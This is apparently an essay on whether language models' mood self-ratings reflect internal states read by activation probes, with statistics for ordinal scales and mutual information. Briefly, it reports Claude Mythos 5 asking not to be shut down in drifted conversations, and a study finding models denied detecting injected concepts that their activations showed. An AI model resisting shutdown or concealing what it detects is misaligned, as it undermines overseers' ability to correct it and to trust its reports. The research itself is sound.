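With a noise variance of 2, raising the variance of the state from 1 to 6 raises the share of rating variance that comes from the state from 0.33 to 0.75, even though the ratings are as noisy as before. Steering increased the entropy of the probe readings from 1.09 to 1.67 bits, so part of the improvement probably came from the greater variation in the state.

### How the bins inflated the entropy

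The revision, which Martorell wrote with Bianchi and retitled *Don't Ask*, covers eight LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 conversations, some on topics chosen to bring out one end of a state.

One correction concerns the comparison between greedy, sampled and expected ratings. In the first version, expected ratings had an entropy of 3.1 to 3.7 bits, far above the other two. Values above 3.32 bits, the maximum for a ten-option scale, were possible only because the calculation sorted the expected ratings, which are continuous, into more than ten bins.

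The entropy of a continuous quantity depends on the width of the bins used to group its values. If the values are spread smoothly, halving the bin width adds about one bit, even though the ratings haven't changed. For example, counting 5.11 and 5.29 as different answers gives a higher entropy than counting both as 5.

In the revision, all three kinds of rating share the same ten bins.

| Rating | Entropy in the first version (bits) | Entropy in the revision (bits) | Correlation with the wellbeing probe after the question |
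|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.03–1.1 | at most 1.06 | 0.35 |
| Sampled | 0.68–2.1 | 1.35 for wellbeing | 0.31 |
| Expected | 3.1–3.7 | about 0.9–1.5 | 0.44 |

The models and conversations had changed as well, so the shared bins may not account for the whole drop. The expected rating has lost its large advantage in entropy but keeps a modest advantage in its correlation with the probe, which matters more. Squaring the correlations gives 12% of the variance for greedy ratings, 10% for sampled ratings and 19% for expected ratings. The expected rating is still the best choice when the interface returns probabilities.

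### Before and after the question

The correlations in the table use a probe reading taken after the rating question, at the token where the model is about to answer. A reading from before the question matters more to a designer who wants to know the model's state during the conversation. Martorell and Bianchi compared four places to read the probe, including one in the original conversation, where the user continued without asking for a rating.

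The associations below give the change in the rating, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation change in the probe's output. They are averages over the eight models, after removing the average change from turn to turn.

| Where the program read the probe | Wellbeing | Interest | Focus | Impulsivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the response before the question | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
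| At the token where that response begins | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| After the question, just before the rating | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| At the start of the next ordinary response | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Eight models and four states make 32 combinations. Before the question, the association was positive and significant in 13 of them, and in those 13 the probe explained an average of 2.0% of the variance in the ratings. After the question, the association was positive and significant in 19, and in those the probe explained an average of 13.6%.

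If ratings and readings both followed a bell curve, these shares would convert into mutual information as

$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 - R^2)$$

That gives about 0.015 bits before the question and 0.105 bits after it. A single rating would therefore provide almost no information about the probe reading during the conversation.

Averaging only the significant cases inflates both figures, because some associations pass the threshold partly by chance. Over all 32 combinations, the probe still explained more of the variance after the question (8.4%) than before it (1.0%).

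Another worry is that the readings before the question average over a whole response, while the reading after it comes from a single token. The second row of the table addresses this with a reading from only the first token of the response, which is about as weakly associated with the rating as the average over the response.

The question asked how the model felt "right now", which may have been the wrong moment to ask about. Martorell and Bianchi therefore also asked how the model had felt while writing its last response. This raised the association with the earlier reading by 0.03 to 0.05 for interest, focus and impulsivity, but made no significant difference for wellbeing. None of the four associations exceeded 0.11.

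### Why the early correlations disappeared

The first version reported correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 for LLaMA 3.2 3B. In the revision, none of the four associations measured before the question were significant for that model. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the near-perfect match for wellbeing and interest shrank to associations of 0.07 and 0.11.

Removing the drift over turns explains some of the change. In the revision, wellbeing ratings rose by 0.70 points between the first and the tenth turn, while the wellbeing probe fell by 0.63 standard deviations, towards "sad". Someone who relied on the ratings would have concluded that the models were growing happier. Ratings of interest and focus also rose while their probes fell. Without the adjustment for turns, 11 of the 32 associations were significantly negative and only 7 were significantly positive.

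But drift can't be the whole explanation, because the first version also reported sizeable correlations across conversations at the same turn. In the revision, those correlations averaged 0.13 at the first turn and 0.08 to 0.09 later on. The direction of the drift did not replicate either, since the interest and focus probe readings in LLaMA 3.2 3B rose over the conversation in the first version and fell in the revision.

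It isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the new conversations rather than other changes. The revision uses far more data and more controls, so it deserves more weight. Anyone planning a similar study would be safer repeating it on a second set of conversations before trusting a high correlation.

### What asking does to the state

*Don't Ask* also reports that the rating question itself changed the probe reading, by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the start of the next ordinary response. On average, readings moved towards "sad", "bored", "distracted" and "impulsive".

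The subject of the question made little difference. Martorell and Bianchi tried six questions, including some about the text's length and formality and one about the user's state. Each shifted the readings by a median of 2.8 to 3.1 standard deviations, on average in the same direction. So the shift does not depend on asking the model about its feelings.

A constant shift would do little harm. If every reading fell by three standard deviations, the conversations would keep the same order, and ratings could still rank them correctly. But the question also changed the order. Readings at the starts of two successive ordinary responses correlated at 0.41 to 0.58, depending on the state. Readings just before the rating correlated at only 0.00 to 0.17 with those at the start of the next ordinary response.

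Some of the conversation's influence remains after the question. Across conversations compared at the same turn, the correlation between the rating and the reading after the question rose from 0.14 at the first turn to 0.30 in turns seven to ten. If the question had removed that influence, the correlation should not have changed with the length of the conversation.

Martorell and Bianchi cite a similar problem in people. In an experiment by Kassam and Mendes (2013), asking people to report an emotion changed their bodily response to it. In a language model, the explanation may be more mundane. The model is about to write a single digit instead of a few helpful sentences, and a probe that responds to the tone of the coming text will register that difference. Either way, a rating describes, at best, the model's state while it is answering a questionnaire.

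A designer with access to the activations can at least measure how asking for a mood rating affects the probe reading. The designer also asks a neutral question in the same format, such as a rating of the last answer's length, and takes a probe reading after each question. If both questions move the reading equally, the movement is unrelated to mood.

### Steering before and after the question

Steering the model throughout the conversation, as in the first version, can't show which part of the conversation the rating depends on. The steering is still active when the model chooses its digit, so it may change the rating directly rather than through anything like a remembered mood.

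Whole-conversation steering worked less consistently in the revision. It moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations and in the opposite direction in two. The average change in rating between negative and positive steering was 2.1 points for wellbeing and about one point for each of the other states. But in Gemma 1B, steering towards "impulsive" lowered the impulsivity rating by 4.6 points, and in Gemma 4B, steering towards "happy" had no measurable effect on the happiness rating.

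Any strong disturbance might change a rating, so Martorell and Bianchi also steered two models along 20 random directions at the same strength. In LLaMA 3.2 3B, steering with the probe changed ratings of interest, focus and impulsivity more than any random direction did. For wellbeing, seven random directions moved the rating more than the probe did. In the one-billion-parameter LLaMA, only the wellbeing probe had a larger effect than all the random directions, some of which moved ratings by almost four points. A change under steering is therefore weak evidence unless it is larger than the changes random directions produce.

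The most informative test applied the steering to only part of the text. The words of the conversation stayed the same, so any effect had to travel through the activations. These are the changes in LLaMA 3.2 3B's ratings, in points:

| Where the steering applied | Wellbeing | Interest | Focus | Impulsivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, question and answer | 0.46 | 0.65 | 2.75 | 1.54 |
| Everything before the question | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
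| Only the latest response | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| From the question onwards | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.86 | 1.36 |

Steering the latest response moved the probe reading there by 9 to 16 times its usual spread, but the ratings barely changed. If the model based its happiness rating on its earlier activations, a shift that large should have changed the rating. Focus is a partial exception, since steering everything before the question had 29% of the full effect.

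This is the clearest evidence in the revision, though it comes from one small model. It also shows that the causal claim in the first version was too strong, because the ratings depended almost entirely on activations that arose after the question.

### Which state, and whose?

A happiness rating should follow the happiness probe more closely than the focus probe. Martorell and Bianchi compared each rating with all four probes, using probe readings taken after the question, where the associations were strongest. The matching probe had the strongest association in 9 of the 32 combinations, compared with about eight expected by chance.

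In an extreme case, LLaMA 3.2 3B's focus ratings had an association of 0.67 with the wellbeing probe, 0.43 with the interest probe and 0.03 with the focus probe. Someone who had measured only this model's wellbeing and focus ratings might have thought they were separate reports, when the focus ratings were mostly a copy of the wellbeing ratings.

The probes overlap, since a happy tone is often an interested one, but their similarity explained only 3–11% of the variation in these mismatched associations. The ratings also correlated with one another in ways that the probes did not. Wellbeing and focus ratings correlated at 0.42, while the corresponding probes correlated at −0.05 before the question and 0.16 after it. The interest and impulsivity probes correlated at −0.53 before the question, yet the ratings of interest and impulsivity had a slight positive correlation. A general impression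 that the conversation is going well, or a habit of choosing certain numbers across scales, would produce this pattern.

The other comparison tested whose state the rating describes. In separate copies of the conversation, the models rated the assistant in the third person and rated the user.

| State | Association of the self-rating with the rating of the assistant | Association with the rating of the user |
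|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Interest | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Focus | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Impulsivity | 0.31 | 0.27 |

If self-ratings described the model in particular, the values in the left-hand column should be far higher than those in the right-hand column. They are only slightly higher for three states, and for focus the model's self-rating was closer to its rating of the user.

A mood rating that rises and falls with the user's apparent mood probably summarises the conversation. Some agreement between the two is natural, because a cheerful user and a cheerful assistant often go together. A designer who can't read activations can still check for this with only two extra questions.

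### What the probes can and cannot settle

All of this depends on the probes, and their validation leaves some doubt about what they measure. For each combination of model and state, a judge model compared pairs of responses, one steered towards each end of the probe. When it had to pick the one that sounded happier, more interested, more focused or more impulsive, it was right in 63–97% of cases, with a median of 82%. Martorell and Bianchi also told the models to respond "in the happiest way possible" or in the opposite way. The probes distinguished the two kinds of response in all 32 combinations, and the difference was significant in 31.

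Both tests show that the probes detect how a response sounds. A model instructed to sound happy may, like an actor, not be happy. If a model had a mood that its text did not express, these probes could miss it even if the ratings followed it. The weak associations before the question therefore don't prove that the ratings carry no information about mood. They do show that the ratings barely follow even the mood expressed in the response just before, which would have been easier to follow than an unexpressed one.

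The stronger associations after the question raise the opposite doubt, that the probe may partly measure the rating itself. At the token just before the answer, the activations must already contain much of what determines the digit, so the probe will pick up the rating if the direction for "happy" overlaps with the direction for "about to write a high number".

Martorell and Bianchi found that happiness ratings were far more weakly associated with readings taken after the question about length (0.07) than with those taken after the question about happiness (0.33). They conclude that the rating is tied to the state its own question produces. But the model is about to output the happiness digit only after the happiness question, so a probe that reads the upcoming digit would give the same result. The 13.6% is therefore better read as an upper estimate of how much the ratings reflect a state.

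Reversing the scale could help to show whether a probe reads the model's state or the coming digit. If 0 meant "very happy" and 9 meant "not happy at all", a probe that reads the state should give higher values when the ratings are lower, while one that reads the digit should still give higher values when the ratings are higher.

The models were also small and quantized, meaning their internal numbers were rounded to save memory. Rounding adds noise and could hide a weak association, but the associations after the question still appeared in the same quantized models.

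Model size is harder to dismiss. Between one and 27 billion parameters, the association before the question did not grow significantly in either model family that included several sizes. In the LLaMA models, it rose by 0.010 per doubling in size, with a margin of error from −0.002 to 0.021. Even at 0.021 per doubling, five more doublings would add only about 0.1, and nobody knows whether the trend would hold that far.

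Other results did improve with model size. Self-ratings became easier to distinguish from ratings of the user, and ratings of different states overlapped less. Larger models may therefore give more specific answers without having better access to their earlier state.

### Anthropic's ratings and emotion probes

Anthropic's system cards include welfare assessments of much larger models. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, interviewers used the 7-point scale they later used for Mythos 5.1. They held about 40 interviews on each of 41 questions, only some of which called for a rating. The average was 4.51, the highest of the models compared.

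Researchers at Anthropic then compared these ratings with the activity of 57 emotion probes. These probes, unlike those in *Don't Ask*, come from invented stories in which characters experience a given emotion. The strongest rank correlations for Mythos 5 were between 0.3 and 0.4 in size. Ratings tended to be higher when the probe for "refreshed" was more active (0.40) and lower when the probe for "exasperated" was more active (−0.37).

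A correlation of 0.40 corresponds to 16% of the variance, close to the 13.6% in the small models. Anthropic also read the probes at a similar point, the start of the turn in which the model gave its rating, so these probes too may have detected the answer the model was about to give. Reading the probes before the rating request would better test whether the number reflects the model's state during the interview.

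The strongest of the 57 correlations, 0.40, could be due to chance if the ratings differ mainly between questions. Chance would hardly ever produce a correlation that large across well over a thousand independent interviews, but these interviews repeat at most 41 questions. The effective sample could therefore be about 40, and the largest of 57 unrelated correlations would often reach 0.4 in a sample that small. The signs of the correlations make chance a less likely explanation, because pleasant emotions went with high ratings and unpleasant ones with low ratings.

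Differences between questions could also make ratings correlate with probe readings without any introspection. The unpleasant words in a question about abusive users, for example, may activate the probe for exasperation and separately lead to a low rating. Anthropic warns that its probes respond to wording and context. Measuring the correlation across interviews that ask the same question would rule out this explanation.

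The card reports that the emotion probes gave more positive readings when the prompt introduced the questions as an interview by the company's model welfare team. This is a small parallel to the finding that questions change the state, and it means that a welfare interview may raise the readings it is meant to collect.

Ratings in these interviews vary with the preceding conversation. The June card describes three long conversations in which Mythos 5 had drifted from its usual character, for instance by asking not to be shut down. When Anthropic added the interview questions to the end of these transcripts, the ratings were more negative than in ordinary interviews. This is evidence against a fixed habit of answering 4 or 5, but it doesn't show access to an internal state, since the model could reread the complaints in the transcript.

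An earlier card, for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, gives a more direct hint that self-ratings restate what is in the text. Anthropic had a judge model rate the sentiment of each interview from its transcript, and the judge's ratings were highly correlated with Mythos Preview's own, so an outside reader could have given similar ratings.

The April card also reports that 43.2% of Mythos Preview's answers were mildly negative, 20.9% neutral and 33.8% mildly positive, which leaves 2.1% for the other four points. The entropy is about 1.6 bits out of a possible 2.81, so the 7-point scale worked in practice as a 3-point scale.

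These percentages imply an average of about 3.9, slightly on the negative side. In the June card, the same model averaged 4.43. Between the two assessments, Anthropic replaced 17 topics with 41 questions and changed the interviewing model from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8. The resulting half-point difference is four times the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 in June. Averages from different cards should not go into one chart, even though the cards use the same seven-point scale.

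The card for Claude Opus 5 again describes the model's view of its circumstances as mildly positive, and Anthropic calls that view stable. Together, the cards support comparisons between models that answered the same questions from the same interviewer. They also offer modest evidence that ratings and emotion probes reflect something in common, but they don't show whether it is a mood.

### Preferences and emotion probes

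A slightly different test uses the model's preferences among tasks. For the April card, Anthropic ranked tasks by how often Mythos Preview chose them in pairwise comparisons, then correlated the ranking with readings from emotion probes. When the prompt asked which task the model would most enjoy, preference for a task correlated positively with the "awestruck" probe (0.42) and negatively with the "indifferent" probe (−0.58).

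When the question was instead where the model could be most helpful, the strongest positive correlation was with "desperate" (0.48). Presumably the model chose tasks from users in urgent need, and the probe detected the users' desperation. Anthropic notes that its probes represent the emotions of any character in the text, including the user and people in stories. A high distress reading during a rating may therefore reflect someone else's distress, not the model's.

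Researchers can also test stated preferences against behaviour. The two matched fairly well in Tagliabue and Dung's virtual rooms, but Eleos AI Research found a weaker match when it independently assessed Mythos Preview for the April card. The model was largely consistent in reporting which tasks it preferred, but among harmless tasks these reports only weakly predicted which ones it would take on. Reports about harmful tasks are easier to get right because every Claude model strongly avoids them.

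### Planted concepts, denials and rephrased questions

Lindsey's experiments with injected concepts offer the best evidence that a report can depend on an internal state at all. The researcher knows exactly what the state is, so no probe is needed to measure it. But the injected patterns were strong and artificial, and even the best models usually missed them. When models did notice a pattern, they reported a word rather than an amount. Noticing a sudden foreign pattern is a different task from judging whether a mild mood is a 5 or a 6.

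The nearest numerical equivalent is the part-by-part steering of LLaMA 3.2 3B, where a large change to the model's internal state before the question left most ratings unchanged. This is compatible with Lindsey's result, because Lindsey's best models were far larger and were told to look for an injected thought.

A model may also detect more than it reports. Martorell cites Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026), who found signs in a model's activations that it had detected an earlier injection even when it denied this in its written answer. This is another reason to read probabilities where possible.

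Kaiser and Enderby (2026) used activations to check denials instead of ratings. They asked open models whether they were conscious, and the models generally said no. Classifiers trained on the activations gave no clear sign of a contrary belief, which counts against the idea that the denials conceal one. However, a model could be right about whether it is conscious and still be unable to rate its state at a given moment.

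Rephrasing a question requires no access to activations, so designers can use it to test any model. Tagliabue and Dung found that rewording a wellbeing questionnaire changed Claude models' answers. The simplest interpretation is that the answers do not measure a fixed level of wellbeing, and that designers should report at least an average over many phrasings.

*Don't Ask* complicates that reading a little, because if a question changes the state, two phrasings might create two different states, and both answers could be accurate. On an open model, a designer can check by comparing the probe's output after each phrasing. If the rating changes and the probe's output does not, the wording has probably changed only the number. If both change, the rating may be following a state that the question produced, and it won't describe the model's state before the question.

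## Analysing ordinal ratings and comparing candidate scales

Many of the comparisons so far use averages, including Anthropic's averages over interviews and every expected rating. These averages assume that the points on a scale are evenly spaced, which may not be true of ordinal data. An analyst therefore needs to know when a conclusion depends on the spacing, including when choosing between two scales.

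### How recoding can reverse a comparison

Suppose a model rates its mood from 0 to 9 in two conversations. In the first, it puts half of its probability on 4 and half on 8, so the expected rating is 6. In the second, it puts all of its probability on 5, so the expected rating is 5. The mood seems better in the first conversation.

This treats the step from 4 to 5 as equal to each of the steps from 5 to 8. If the first step is much larger, a better coding might count a 5 as 7, a 6 as 7⅓ and a 7 as 7⅔, leaving the other ratings unchanged. The ratings stay in the same order, but the averages become 6 and 7, so the second conversation now has the higher average.

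Averages of sampled ratings also depend on the assumed spacing between scale points. Even a rank correlation between expected ratings and a criterion depends on it, because each expected rating is already an average before ranking. The median does not depend on spacing, but it misses most small shifts in probability.

Some comparisons survive every recoding that keeps the order. If $f(k)$ is the value assigned to rating $k$, the difference between the averages of two sets of ratings, A and B, is

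$$E_A[f(r)] - E_B[f(r)] = \sum_k \big(f(k+1)-f(k)\big)\,\big(P_A(r>k) - P_B(r>k)\big)$$

The first bracket is the size of the step from $k$ to $k+1$, which is always positive. The second is the difference between A's and B's shares of ratings above $k$. If A's share is at least as large as B's for every $k$, no order-preserving recoding can give B a higher mean.

The two conversations above fail this test because the second distribution has more probability above 4 (100% against 50%) but less above 5 (0% against 50%). The earlier pair with expected ratings of 7.4 and 6.6 passes because the first distribution has more probability above 6 (100% against 60%) and above 7 (40% against 0%), and the two are equal at every other cut.

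When a comparison fails, the next thing to find out is how uneven the steps would have to be to reverse it. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, measure unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the step sizes by its largest possible value. The score is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole scale. Recoding the 5 as 7 scores 0.27, but the mildest recoding that makes the two averages equal scores 0.125. It makes the step from 4 to 5 about 1.7 points long and each of the next three steps about 0.6.

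People's scales are about that uneven. Kaiser and Lepinteur asked British and American adults to place the 11 points of a life satisfaction scale along a line, at the distances they had in mind when answering. The average score was 0.174 among the 883 who passed the attention and comprehension checks. No comparable estimate seems to exist for language models, but they tend to favour certain numerals, which is a reason to expect uneven steps.

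### False alarms, misses and reversals

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, examined every article that mentioned "Likert", the usual name for this kind of rating scale, in three psychology journals. All the articles that analysed ordinal data treated the numbers as evenly spaced. Liddell and Kruschke show that this can lead researchers to find a difference where none exists, miss a real one, or get its direction wrong.

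All three can happen even if the steps are equal, because the top rating has no upper limit. Suppose a model's underlying mood follows a bell curve across conversations, and the model rounds it to the nearest point on a 7-point scale. Anything above 6.5 becomes a 7. The table shows the average ratings for four sets of conversations.

| Set | Average mood | Standard deviation of mood | Average rating |
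|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 6.48 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 2 | 5.94 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 2 | 6.21 |
| 4 | 7.6 | 2 | 6.47 |

Comparing set 1 with set 2 gives a false alarm, comparing it with set 3 gives a reversal, and comparing it with set 4 gives a miss. In the three varied sets, the scale records the bad moods in full but cuts off the very good ones, which lowers the average. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* illustrates all three errors by plotting the average rating against the mean and spread of the underlying quantity.

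According to Liddell and Kruschke, averaging the answers to several questions does not help. If every question has the same ceiling, every answer is distorted in the same direction.

Comparing the shares of ratings above each cut detects the reversal but not the false alarm. In the false alarm, set 1 has at least as large a share as set 2 above every cut, so no recoding of the ratings could change which average is higher. The error comes from differences in mood, which the ratings don't record, among conversations that all received a 7.

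*Don't treat ordinal data as metric* (2018) analysed the star ratings of 30 films in two ways, once as evenly spaced numbers and once with an ordered probit model, which doesn't assume even spacing. The two rankings differed considerably. One film came well above another in the ordered probit analysis but below it when the stars were treated as evenly spaced. The ordered probit model also reproduced the actual distributions of stars much more closely.

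### The case for using averages anyway

Some statisticians think these warnings go too far. *Why Ordinal Variables Can (Almost) Always Be Treated as Continuous Variables* (2020) points out that the usual alternative also makes an unproven assumption, that a bell curve lies behind the ratings. Simulations that seem to show the harm of averaging typically generate their data from such a curve, so they favour the method that assumes one. Simulating data that favour treating ratings as plain numbers would be just as easy. The article is about factor analysis, which looks for a few traits behind the answers to many questions, but the objection applies more widely. Estimating the spacing between options from how often people choose each one is not obviously better than assuming the spacing is equal.

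Others defend averages with evidence on how people use scales. In *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2021) argue that people use them roughly linearly. They found in German survey data that, for many demographic variables, no plausible recoding could reverse the sign of the link with happiness.

Kaiser and Lepinteur tested the question on 73 economics papers on wellbeing, with more than 28,000 coefficients. About 60% of the results could be reversed by some recoding, and about 25% by a plausible one. Of the estimates originally significant at the 0.1% level, about 95% stayed significant at the 5% level under any recoding. Estimates with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 were fragile, and so were ratios, such as how much income would make up for losing a job.

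For self-ratings, it seems reasonable to report averages when a difference is large, holds at every cut point on the scale and doesn't depend on ratings crowded at one end. A small difference needs a second analysis. Statements such as "the model's mood improved twice as much" require equal steps between points, which no study has established for language models. Evidence from human studies is of limited use here because it describes how people space the points.

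### The ordered probit model

In *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) explain how to analyse ratings without assuming equal steps. The ordered probit model supposes that each rating comes from a continuous level that the analyst can't observe. Thresholds $\tau_1 < \tau_2 < \dots$ cut this continuum into sections, one for each rating. If the level has mean $\eta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

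$$P(r = k) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_k - \eta}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_{k-1} - \eta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. The lowest rating has no lower threshold and the highest has no upper one.

With three ratings, thresholds at −1 and 1, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the probabilities of the lowest, middle and highest ratings are 16%, 68% and 16%. If something in the conversation raises the mean by 0.5, they become 7%, 62% and 31%. The software fits the model by finding the thresholds and the shift that best explain the observed ratings.

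Bürkner and Vuorre applied the model to 829 Americans' opinions on whether the government should fund stem-cell research. The estimated thresholds between the four options were −1.25, −0.64 and 0.57, so "probably not fund" covered 0.61 standard deviations and "probably fund" covered 1.21, about twice as much. People with liberal religious beliefs were 0.31 standard deviations more favourable than those with moderate beliefs. When the model allowed the groups to vary by different amounts, the standard deviation of liberals' opinions was 1.26 times that of moderates', and the difference in favourability rose to 0.41.

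Allowing for unequal spread is what protects against the errors in the mood table, so a designer should include it when comparing different kinds of conversation. Repeated ratings also need an extra term. Bürkner and Vuorre describe a version for people who answer several questions, in which each person and each question has its own shift. For self-ratings, conversations take the place of people:

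$$\eta_{ct} = \beta x_{ct} + u_c$$

Here $x_{ct}$ is the criterion at turn $t$ of conversation $c$, $\beta$ is its effect, and $u_c$ is a shift shared by all the ratings in that conversation.

The model works with whole-number ratings, so it suits greedy or sampled ratings. An analyst with access to the probability of each rating can instead enter every possible rating for a conversation, weighted by its probability, as long as they treat each conversation, rather than each entry, as one observation when calculating margins of error.

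If a language model uses only 6, 7 and 8, the data can locate only two thresholds. The ordered probit model also still assumes a bell curve, and Kaiser and Lepinteur note that economists have shown that similar reversals are possible with such models. The method can't establish that one language model is happier than another, because a higher average could come from a better mood or from lower thresholds, and the ratings alone fit both explanations equally well. Comparing conversations within one language model is safer because the thresholds are more likely to stay the same.

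### When order is enough

Many questions about a scale concern only order, such as whether higher ratings go with higher values of the criterion. For greedy or sampled ratings, a rank correlation is enough to answer this question, as is AUROC when the criterion has two values. Neither statistic changes when the analyst replaces the ratings with other numbers in the same order. Both can also be used with expected ratings, but the analyst should repeat the calculation with a few uneven codings of the digits and check that the result holds.

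Isotonic regression converts ratings into values of the criterion. It assumes only that a higher rating never predicts a lower value, and finds the best-fitting step function that meets this condition. Suppose a model's answers were right in 60% of the cases it rated 6, 75% of the 40 cases it rated 7 and 70% of the 60 cases it rated 8. The drop from 75% to 70% violates the assumption, so the method pools the 7s and 8s. Together they contain 72 right answers out of 100, so both ratings now predict 72% accuracy.

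This is a good way to correct confidence ratings because it produces a probability, which users can interpret regardless of the original spacing. For mood, the result would be a predicted probe reading, so any doubts about the probe would also apply to the prediction. An ordered probit model is worth the effort when the designer needs to estimate the size of a difference, suspects unequal spread, or has to account for several influences at once.

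### A pilot for choosing between scales

The evidence on scale length suggests a range of sensible choices, but the designer needs a pilot to find the best scale for a particular model and question. The pilot works only if the designer fixes the criterion, meaning what the ratings will be compared with, before seeing any ratings. For confidence, the criterion is whether the answer was right. For mood, it might be a difference that the designer creates, such as 100 conversations with a friendly user and 100 with a hostile one. It might also be a probe reading, taken before the question because asking changes the reading. A scale that can't separate the friendly conversations from the hostile ones is unlikely to detect anything subtler, though separating them doesn't show that the model introspects.

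The designer then tests every combination of the main choices. For example, a bipolar mood question could use a short scale and a long one, each without a midpoint (1–6 and 1–10) and with one (1–7 and 1–11). Each of these four scales could have labels only at the ends or at every point, which makes eight prompts. With 200 conversations, that takes 1,600 questions, each asked in a separate copy of the conversation. Comparing reading methods adds no questions if the interface returns probabilities.

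Testing scale design choices in combination matters because they may interact. For example, labelling every point might help on a seven-point scale but confuse the model on an eleven-point scale, and a designer who tested labels on only one length would miss this.

Everything else should stay the same, including the question, the strength of the end labels, the answer instructions, the place in the conversation and the model version. Non-answers should be counted for each scale. If a model refuses to rate the difficult conversations on one scale but not on another, the first scale will look better because its ratings cover only the easy conversations.

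The designer should choose the scale on half of the conversations and measure its performance on the other half, because the best score among several scales tends to be too high. Suppose all eight scales are equally good, with a true AUROC of 0.60. With 50 conversations from each state, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.057. If the errors were independent, the highest of the eight estimates would on average be 1.4 standard errors too high, at about 0.68. Because the scales are tested on the same conversations, their errors are partly correlated, which reduces the overestimate but doesn't remove it.

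The split has to keep each conversation whole. Ratings from the same conversation resemble one another, so putting turn 3 in one half and turn 4 in the other would let the first half predict the second. The resemblance also reduces the amount of evidence. If each conversation supplies $m$ ratings that correlate at $\rho$, then $N$ ratings are worth only about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

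independent ones. Twenty ratings from each of ten conversations, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about 19 ratings, not 200. The simplest remedy is to calculate margins of error by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing whole conversations at random, with replacement, and recalculating the result each time. Each draw should include a conversation's ratings on all the scales, because they share the same conversations.

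It is also worth deciding in advance to keep the simplest scale unless another clearly beats it on the second half.

### A worked comparison

Suppose we try each of two candidate scales once on 100 conversations in each of two states. On both scales the model uses only two ratings. On scale B, the two ratings are equally common overall, so the entropy is 1 bit. Within each state the split is 70 to 30, which has an entropy of 0.881 bits. The mutual information between rating and state is the difference, 0.119 bits.

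| | Scale A | Scale B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher rating, state 1 | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Higher rating, state 2 | 80 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Entropy of ratings (bits) | 0.610 | 1.000 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.014 | 0.119 |
| Mutual information after correcting for bias (bits) | 0.011 | 0.115 |
| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Scale B provides about eight times as much information about the state before the correction and about ten times as much after it. Scale A's ratings are more consistent within each state mainly because the model nearly always gives the same answer, so their consistency is not evidence that Scale A is better.

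If the two scales had used separate conversations, the difference of 0.104 bits would have a standard error of about 0.04. Scale B is therefore very probably better, though its advantage could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.19 bits. Neither scale comes close to the one bit needed to identify the state every time.

### Why long scales look better than they are

Estimates of mutual information come out too high in small samples. The usual method counts how often each rating occurs in each state, so chance differences between the states inflate the estimate (Ince, Schultz and Panzeri, 2015, *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*).

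Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, give the approximate size of the error. With $S$ states, $R$ ratings in use and $N$ independent items, it is

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{(S-1)(R-1)}{2N\ln 2}$$

For two states and 200 items, the bias is about 0.004 bits with two ratings in use and about 0.07 bits with twenty. The corrected figures in the table are the original figures minus 0.004 bits.

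The correction can change which scale scores higher. Suppose a third scale, C, uses twenty different ratings and has a raw score of 0.15 bits on the same 200 conversations. That is higher than scale B's 0.119, but after the correction C has about 0.08 bits and B has 0.115. Ince and colleagues warn neuroscientists about the same problem. A nerve cell's spikes have many more possible exact timings than possible counts, so timing can seem to carry extra information when it doesn't.

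A shuffled control checks the correction against the actual data. The analyst randomly reassigns the states to the conversations, recalculates the mutual information, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars* (2019) notes that shuffled data contain no information by construction, so any mutual information calculated from them is bias. For scales A and B, the shuffled average should be about 0.004 bits. About 7% of the shuffles would match or exceed scale A's 0.014 bits, so it isn't certain that scale A carries any information. Practically none would reach scale B's 0.119 bits.

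A shuffled control has to reassign states between whole conversations, not between single ratings. If the criterion changes from turn to turn, the analyst can swap complete sequences of criterion values between conversations. The control then keeps any drift that all conversations share, so information that comes only from this drift appears in the control too.

The formula and the shuffled control can both overcorrect when some ratings never occur in one of the states. Panzeri and Treves give a more general version that counts the ratings possible in each state, $R_s$, separately:

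$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{\sum_s R_s - R - (S-1)}{2N\ln 2}$$

Suppose twelve of scale C's twenty ratings can occur in each state, with only four in common. The bias is then about 0.011 bits, not 0.07, and scale C does beat scale B. Shuffling hides this because it spreads all twenty ratings over both states. But a larger sample might have included ratings that are missing from one state in the pilot, so counting only the observed ratings makes the correction too small. If the two versions of the correction give different winners, the pilot needs more conversations.

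Another check, described by Ince and colleagues, is to repeat the estimate on halves and quarters of the data. If the score keeps falling as the sample grows, bias is still inflating it, and extending the trend gives an estimate of the value for an unlimited sample. In one of their simulations, the bias became negligible with at least 32 trials per state for every possible response. A scale with twenty ratings in use would need 640 conversations per state to meet that standard.

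Paninski (2003) found that when data are scarce, even corrected estimates can remain biased and standard confidence intervals can greatly understate the error.

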